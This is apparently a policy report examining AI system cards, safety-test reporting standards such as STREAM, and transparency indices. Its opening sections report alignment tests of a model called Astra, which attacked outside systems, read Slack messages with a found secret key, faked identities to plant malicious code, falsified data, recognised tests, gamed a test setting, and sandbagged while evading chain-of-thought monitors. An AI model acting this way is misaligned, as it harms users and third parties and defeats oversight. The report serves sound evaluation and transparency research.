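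The part on alignment concerns whether the model stays within the limits that its developer and users set. OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of its case for release depends on this claim. In one test, the models attempted very hard hacking exercises while a second copy of the answer was on a nearby system outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on the same kind of exercise. It cautions that Astra's result does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere.

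OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to a certain point, let each model produce the next turn, and had another model simulate the software's responses. An automated monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The monitor flagged Astra less often than its predecessor overall, but more often for searching for passwords and keys.

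Two outside organisations tested alignment, and their results are less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade using it. In some runs it invented false identities and contributed harmless code to gain software developers' trust before trying to add malicious code. OpenAI's account of this test gives no matching figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it cannot be used to check the claim that Astra is the better of the two. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

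Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included a remark that it was being tested. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

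Models such as Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor it for bad intentions, usually with the help of another model. OpenAI reports that this monitoring has become less reliable. When asked to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as with alternating capital letters, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length chains, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for the earlier model, so it depends less on writing its reasoning down.

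OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because of the alignment results, so the weaknesses in those results matter more. If Astra behaves well partly because it recognises tests, OpenAI has less reason for confidence and a weaker way to check how Astra behaves. OpenAI partly addressed this by excluding the replayed tasks in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But this removes only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra tends to write down less.

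**Dangerous capabilities.** OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four tests for this level and compares the results with those of human experts.

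| Test | Expert level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

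A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, so OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate. Astra then passes the expert level in three tests, but passes the one on practical know-how only because of this adjustment. OpenAI treats the model as High and keeps the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI uses four other tests to decide whether Astra could help an expert create a new kind of biological threat, a capability it classes as Critical. Astra fell short of the threshold in all four. In one, it had to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function. Its predictions scored 0.40 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the threshold was 0.60. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. The decision not to apply stricter safeguards therefore depends on where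 OpenAI set the threshold as well as on how Astra performed.

The outside tester for biology, the non-profit SecureBio, had access to a version of Astra trained not to refuse requests, which most outsiders never see. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, but on another test it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. In its account of this work, OpenAI does not explain what effect the results had on the model's rating.

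The cybersecurity results point to more danger. To count as Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Astra got full marks on a public test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of these flaws from its training, so it also tested the model on flaws made public after its training data ended. Astra easily beat its predecessor on these too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. The security company Irregular also tested the model. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks and changed its programme for giving trusted users more access. Companies have an incentive to play down danger, so this admission is more believable than a reassuring result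 would be, although a Critical rating also advertises the model's abilities.

### Anthropic's cards and risk reports

Anthropic argues for release partly by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, states in its summary that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The comparison saves the company and its readers from going through the same argument again, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

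It also means a careful reader has to go back to the earlier card. The card's original summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. A month later, the argument for Opus 5 rested partly on the corrected rating.

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. In one, it explains that its system cards analyse only some dimensions of risk, mainly whether a model has capabilities that could be dangerous, and that the risk report goes further. This division resembles the UK government's distinction between information about one model and information about how a company manages risk. Separating the two makes sense because a company's security does not change with each release, but a customer who reads only the system card gets an incomplete account of the risk.

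### What each reader can decide

The parts about AI agents give deployers the most practical help. A company that wants an agent to handle purchases can see that Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, and in 4.3% with instructions on when to ask for approval. The company might reasonably decide to have a person approve every payment. Reading OpenAI's summaries of the agent's reasoning may not be enough to monitor it, because AISI found up to 80% of these summaries missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

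The published results are less useful to a hospital. OpenAI gives Astra 64.7 out of 100 on a test of tasks for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the table has no separate results for different specialties or groups of patients. Mitchell and colleagues warned against this kind of average. The hospital could use the score to choose which models to try, but would then have to test them on its own kind of cases. It would also have to check for corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly, so anyone who compared models in the first 19 days used incorrect scores.

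Other developers and outside evaluators can learn from the tests that went wrong. In one biology test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many of the candidates were correct. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out that only one was correct, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true". A rival using a similar test can check for the same flaw. Researchers can also compare cards without access to any model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were.

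A regulator can use a system card to find the weak points in a company's argument and decide what to ask. For Astra, the regulator might ask for the 34 serious cases from the replayed tasks, or for the experts' answers behind the biology thresholds. The regulator can't settle these points from the card alone, because the company keeps the full test records. A system card serves a similar purpose to the public assessment report on a new medicine, except that the company that wants to release the product writes it.

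The public can read OpenAI's seven-point summary in a few minutes and learn that the company considers Astra safer than its predecessor in most respects. OpenAI also tests factual accuracy on conversations where users had reported an error, and Astra made substantially fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be a reason to prefer Astra, but a patient who asks it about a medicine still has to check the answer elsewhere.

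## Reporting safety tests so that outsiders can judge them

System cards contain many test scores, but an outsider can't judge a score without knowing how the developer got it. Suppose a card reports that a model scored 52% on a virology test. The questions might come from a textbook, or from problems that only working virologists encounter. Experts might score 90% on them, or 20%. The model might have refused half the questions, or had ten attempts at each. The outsider also doesn't know whether the developer would have acted differently if the score had been 80%.

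In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio published most of the context needed to judge the result. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems and leaves out overtly hazardous material. SecureBio ran it at least ten times and reports a margin of 0.3 points either way. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content, and the model refused no questions. The model outscored every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only some of the questions. These details would let another biologist dispute the result. But only OpenAI could explain what score would have changed the decision about releasing the model, because SecureBio doesn't make that decision.

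### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues turned this kind of context into a checklist for developers, with 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society before publishing it. The checklist covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for chemical and biological risks. It does not fully cover red-teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps human participants.

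| Group | Number of criteria | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker and weapon the test bears on; scores that would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
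| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the prompts, tools and limits on computing |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored, and how much time and help they had; or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
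| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; evidence that would have changed it; a forecast for the coming months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

Each criterion is worth one point, half a point or nothing. A report gets half a point for giving the number and qualifications of its human experts, and the full point if it also explains how the developer recruited them. It gets half a point for naming the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. For the full point, it must also state whether the developer had registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible outside body. McCaslin and colleagues think a report contains enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

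Elicitation means the prompts, tools and settings that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In one of the standard's invented examples, the same model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% with extra supporting software, more computing time and credit for the best of five answers. In another invented example, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If that threshold applied to the first example, a developer could rule out the danger by reporting only the 47.3% and omitting the 63.7%.

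Reports also vary in how many attempts a model gets at each task. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave results over 12 attempts for hacking exercises, but often over a single attempt for tests of self-improvement. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Either figure could be appropriate depending on the purpose, and the higher one can matter because an attacker can often try again, but readers need to know how many attempts a result covers.

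A test's threshold may be able to rule out a danger but not confirm one. A model that fails easy questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through the hard parts, but a high score on those questions doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. STREAM therefore requires developers to explain what each test measures and how strong its evidence is.

All the information has to be in one document. If the creators of a benchmark published expert scores in their own paper and the developer's report omits them, the report gets no credit. This rule would penalise Google for splitting its case for Gemini 3 Pro across three documents. The standard grades only the reporting, so a report could earn full marks for an honest account of a poor test, just as an unhealthy food can have an accurate label.

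### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and the companies published them between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed.

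Two analysts independently scored most of the tests and wrote down their reasons, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three researchers then discussed the scores and settled disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. They sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections before finalising the scores. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might score some criteria differently.

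They counted 23 criteria rather than 28 by counting alternatives, such as human and automated grading, only once. Of the 23, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. These totals take the best result for each criterion from any test in any report, so they overstate how well each of the three companies reported its tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory methods, but 8 of 22 for a test on planning a biological attack. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

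Some gaps in reporting would be easy to close. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. That looks more worrying than the modest improvement on an older model that Google's chart showed. But the virology comparison needs a caveat, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than Gemini had.

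None of the reports gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, or said which specific results would have overturned the conclusion. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps to making them. A reader can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but it didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

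### The virology example

OpenAI's o3 report shows how the format of a test can hide progress. It lists the same score for o3 and an older model, o1, on SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several choices. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and later tested both models that way.

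| Model | Pick one correct answer | Identify all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

Guessing is much less useful in the harder version. A guesser succeeds 20% of the time when one of five choices is right, but only about 3% of the time when any of the 32 possible combinations might be right. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier version could usefully measure. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement in virology, although the newer model scored nine points higher on the harder test.

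The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI didn't have it to follow. OpenAI did mention the one-answer format in the report, but it didn't warn readers how that format might affect the scores. For another test, OpenAI explained clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

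Comparing reports from different years can cause the same confusion. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on the harder version, so the fair comparison for its 52.0% is o3's 44% on that version. Comparing it with o3's 59% on the easier version would wrongly suggest that GPT-5.5 did worse.

### Cards published in 2026

No one appears to have published a STREAM assessment of the 2026 cards, and no developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the standard. Some cards contain parts of what STREAM requires. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2). It concludes that the model has the CB-1 capability but not CB-2, and explains which protections follow. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic considers the model's help to people without weapons expertise limited, but is uncertain how much the model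 might speed up experts' work. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes tests of the model in the setting where outside developers can add their own software, because Meta expects the greatest added risk there. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes expert scores, the effect of refusals, and thresholds for its highest biology rating.

Developers can still report details of elicitation incorrectly. Six days after publishing its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the budget listed for one test from one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to unlimited. Anyone repeating the test from the original card would have given the model a smaller budget than Anthropic did.

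Anthropic may be moving away from the thresholds that STREAM favours. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that since February 2026 Anthropic has put less weight on scores that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. One difficulty with such scores is that a developer can't use a test to rule out a danger once its models pass it easily, and Mythos Preview gets close to full marks on many tests. Human baselines have a similar problem, because frontier models have now overtaken the experts in SecureBio's comparisons.

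McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit a human baseline when it is no longer informative, as long as they provide another point of comparison. But they warn that if each model is compared only with other models, every new one can look acceptable next to the last while the danger gradually grows. Anthropic's argument for Opus 5 has this weakness, because it relies partly on the judgement that Opus 5 poses no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the June 2026 card that covers Mythos 5, Anthropic calls its decision that Mythos 5 lacks the CB-2 capability "much less clear" than for earlier models.

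Anthropic has a reasonable case for using an overall assessment, which can take account of evidence that no single threshold captures. Reed and colleagues accept this, but still want developers to publish in advance a list of some results that would suggest a higher risk. Developers could depart from the list later if they explained why. Without such a list, an outsider can't tell careful judgement from a decision the company would have made whatever the results.

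STREAM also requires a report to list the safeguards that were active during a test, but it doesn't cover how well they would stop a determined attacker. That is a growing part of the case for release, and the decision to release a model that already has dangerous capabilities depends heavily on it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. Even a card with full marks under STREAM might therefore leave a regulator unable to judge the release.

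### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to fill in the details, whereas *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers existing information about benchmarks of all kinds on a public website. The project launched in June 2026 with 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each card combines a description of the benchmark, a record of the test run and basic facts about the model.

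Leaderboards usually list a model, a benchmark and a score. Evaluation Cards identify each score more precisely, with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, a section of it, and the scoring rule. For example, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" is recorded as its accuracy on the advanced section of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The two versions of the virology test should get separate entries under this system because they use different scoring rules.

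The website then checks each result for four things:

- whether the record includes the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test;
- how much documentation exists for the benchmark;
- whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark has;
- whether different reports of the score used similar settings and reached similar results.

The website's research view lists the missing settings by name. Its summary view, for policymakers and other non-specialists, describes the same gap in a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Unlike the UK government's scheme, the website gives officials and the public the same evidence, and readers who start with the summary can switch to the details.

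The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the cards, but the team has not yet run systematic usability tests. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, suggests testing whether readers can find an evaluation's conditions and recognise unsupported claims. This would resemble the test patients take on a medicine leaflet and would show whether a plainer card helps readers make better judgements.

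Outsiders could probably repeat very few tests from the published record. Reuel and colleagues looked at 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of an answer or the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of models and benchmarks. For these pairs, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

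Independent checks are also rare. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences could be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for.

The figures describe what the website collected, so they probably overstate how much developers leave out. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation, but the website had matched detailed descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A setting could also appear in a long system card that nobody had added to the database. None of the four checks covers the developer's decision about whether to release a model, so a card could contain every setting needed to repeat a biology test and still leave a regulator unable to tell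 what score should prevent a release.

### Would more detail spoil the tests or help attackers?

Most of STREAM's criteria don't involve publishing test questions, so meeting them shouldn't make the tests less useful. Developers can object to detailed reports because a later model may train on questions that reach the internet and score well from memory. OpenAI suspected this when Astra got full marks on known flaws in Chrome's software. But knowing how many experts graded a test or how long they took wouldn't help a model answer the questions. The standard requires only one sample question, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. For Anthropic's private bioweapons test, that would be one of 33.

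Testers can also detect leaks. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on those tasks with the model's results on the shared ones. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them before. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so that it can search for leaked copies. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't work out which tasks to train for.

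The other objection to detailed reporting is that it could help someone make a weapon. A test question might name a dangerous pathogen, and a full account of elicitation might show an attacker how to get better answers from the model. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes sharing some details of biological tests only within trusted expert networks and keeping others entirely private. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report. SecureBio removes hazardous material from its reports, but it doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results, and it tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

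Security is a good reason to withhold some prompts and test questions, and it may explain why none of the three 2025 reports gave full details of elicitation. But it doesn't explain why none of them identified the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer would have raised its risk rating if the model had beaten experts on three of five tests. Publishing that threshold would, however, make it harder for the developer to justify keeping the lower rating if its model met it.

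## How much developers disclose in public

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI companies since 2023 on how much they publish about their main models. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model. Researchers, mostly from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and MIT, ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and award one point for each yes. Only a few of the points are for safety tests. The rest cover matters such as training data, energy use, customers and the company's rules for users.

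### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, including data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, its risks and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. The indicators include disclosure of the five largest sources of licensed training data, and of the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the company's risk tests.

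Some of the rules are lenient enough that a company can earn a point without disclosing the figure. A company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. A company generally also earns the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it explains the contract clearly.

The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and asked each for a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled the reports itself from company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. It left out the rest, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had declined to take part. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

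Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the answers and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company then received its draft scores and could dispute them. On average, companies clarified or corrected about 19 answers and gained nearly 10 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the final score partly reflects how much work a company puts into this exchange.

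### The scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The table shows the most relevant companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
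| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for the lowest score in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI came fourth to seventh out of 13, and Meta came ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

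IBM shows that a company can publish almost everything on the list, but it is not a frontier developer. It put the total cost of one of its models at about $10 million, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions, so IBM probably has less to lose by publishing its methods.

The scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable because the team changed most of the indicators for 2025. It kept nine unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Many of the adapted indicators are stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

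The set of companies scored also changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's website for the project, lists four newcomers, all of which scored 32 or less. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven scored lower in 2025. Large gains by IBM and Writer offset much of that loss, and the published scores imply that the average for the nine fell by only five or six points.

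Stronger evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset, 1.2 trillion tokens, and the computing power and energy it had used, but in 2025 it gave none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. It had also explained in its card for GPT-4 how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its rules, but included far less about this in its card for o3. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4.

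Wan and colleagues connect these withdrawals with AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. They chose the examples to illustrate the trend, so the examples can't show how common it is. A loss of detail also doesn't always leave readers worse off. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it named the type of chip and gave a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss, although the total hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating the computing power that went into the model.

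No 2026 edition appears to have come out. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published by the Brazilian magazine Exame on 13 October 2026, still treated the 2025 results as the latest and warned readers to interpret them carefully because the criteria had changed. The newest scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which their makers have since replaced.

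### What companies leave out

Companies publish most about the rules and safeguards around a model and least about what went into it and how people use it.

| Topic | Average share of points earned in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and water | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
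| How the company obtained its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules for users | 69% |
| Safeguards for businesses that build on the model | 75% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published the results of risk tests at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. Ten companies disclosed no key information about environmental impact.

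Good capability results help sell a model, but publishing its risks could help someone sue the company. Training data also carries legal risk, since several developers are fighting copyright claims and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

Google gave more specific reasons for withholding information. It argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors copy its approach and attackers find weaknesses. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. The concern about competitors is a plausible reason to withhold the figures from the public, but not from a government that can keep them confidential. Anthropic's report repeats one sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators, so readers cannot tell which of those disclosures would really help a rival.

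Both companies describe how they protect their models from theft, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This suggests that a company can say something useful about a sensitive subject without revealing the details.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the team compiled. A company can add facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff, and this matters most for data and computing power. Companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators based on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use. Companies with their own reports still did better, earning an average of 4.6 points out of six, compared with 3.5 for the others. Anthropic, however, outscored the other frontier developers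 in the table without writing a report, though it discussed its draft scores with the team at length.

### What model cards usually omit

The index collects information wherever a company publishes it, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's design, computing requirements and performance scores. Only about 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially, and about 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope, which Mitchell and colleagues had wanted every card to include. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, so a reader comparing two cards may struggle to find the matching sections.

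The researchers then built a scoring system that gives safety tests and severe risks a combined 45% of the total score. Software searches public sources for each topic, and three language models classify the information by majority vote as detailed, superficial or missing. The team scored 50 models this way for less than $3.

The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucination (when a model makes things up) and child safety. Out of a possible 200 points per topic, the 50 models together lost 148 on deception, 124 on hallucination and 116 on child safety. Some of the 50 are vision models, for which a missing section on deception may not matter much.

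The Atlas and the Stanford index give some companies very different scores. xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas, among the best results, but 14 out of 100 in the index. Meta also scores about 80% in the Atlas, but 31 in the index. Newer documents may explain part of the difference for xAI, because the index scored Grok 3 and the Atlas team also reviewed Grok 4.1. They are a less likely explanation for Meta, because both teams examined Llama 4.

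The choice of topics explains more of the difference. The index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other resources, where xAI earned at most three points, while the Atlas gives most weight to safety. The automated grading may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent alongside their own researchers, and it found useful material that people had missed on about 13 indicators per company. But experts also had to remove material that only looked relevant.

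### Late and missing reports

A complete report is of little use to someone who has to choose a model before the report appears. In 2025 Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing these documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

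The index penalises lateness only lightly. To earn the point for risk tests, a company must publish the results when it releases the model, which four companies did but Google did not. A company loses the same single point whether its results are a day late or never appear, although the harm to readers is very different. An outside researcher can still use late results to check the company's claims, but they come too late for a hospital that bought the model in its first week.

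Disclosure in 2026 looks better for some major releases. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on the same day it released the model, and Meta's fuller reporting on Muse Spark suggests that the company's score of 31 is out of date.

A card published on time can still go out of date. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update their documentation after a major change to a model's training, abilities or safeguards. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Amazon and Meta, published no clear system for numbering and retiring versions. Their customers may not know whether a card describes the model they are using.

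### Scores, page counts and usefulness

System cards are now far longer than the original model cards, but length is a poor measure of disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers to the index had grown longer over the years, partly because the team asked for complete answers and partly because companies had begun to explain why they refused to answer. Measuring disclosure by word count would give companies credit for those refusals. IBM, by contrast, answered the question about risk tests with just seven scores, one for each type of harm.

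The index avoids this problem by scoring companies on whether they disclose particular facts, but it gives every fact equal weight. Disclosing water use earns a company as much as disclosing the results of its risk tests. The indicators on risks and safeguards are worth ten points in total, so a company could lose all ten and still score 90. A low total can also obscure high scores in some areas. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for safeguards, the same as Anthropic. Both companies scored zero on the contents of their training data and on computing power. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would learn more from these separate scores than from either company's rank.

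A buyer may also need only a single indicator. Exame gives the example of a law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts and needs to know how the supplier stores them. The index has one point for data retention, and the firm would have to check that indicator because a supplier with a high total could still have failed it. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checks each model's documentation against the EU's Code of Practice instead of producing a general ranking of this kind. This suits a public body that needs to know whether particular documents exist.

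The index's main limitation for studying tiered disclosure is that it measures only what the public can see. If a company gave a government its full test results and published a summary, as the UK government proposed in 2023, it would earn few points for what it gave the government. A low score is therefore good evidence that the public knows little, but not that regulators know little.

The index may still change what companies do, much as nutrition labels led some manufacturers to change their recipes. In 2024, participating companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the index's influence depends on companies' cooperation, and the share that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

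Customers may be a more reliable source of pressure. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products and so have reason to ask about its data and testing. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't always lead to more disclosure. Companies have scored badly on training data in every edition. Wan and colleagues expect the next improvement there to come from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used.

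## What the law requires at release

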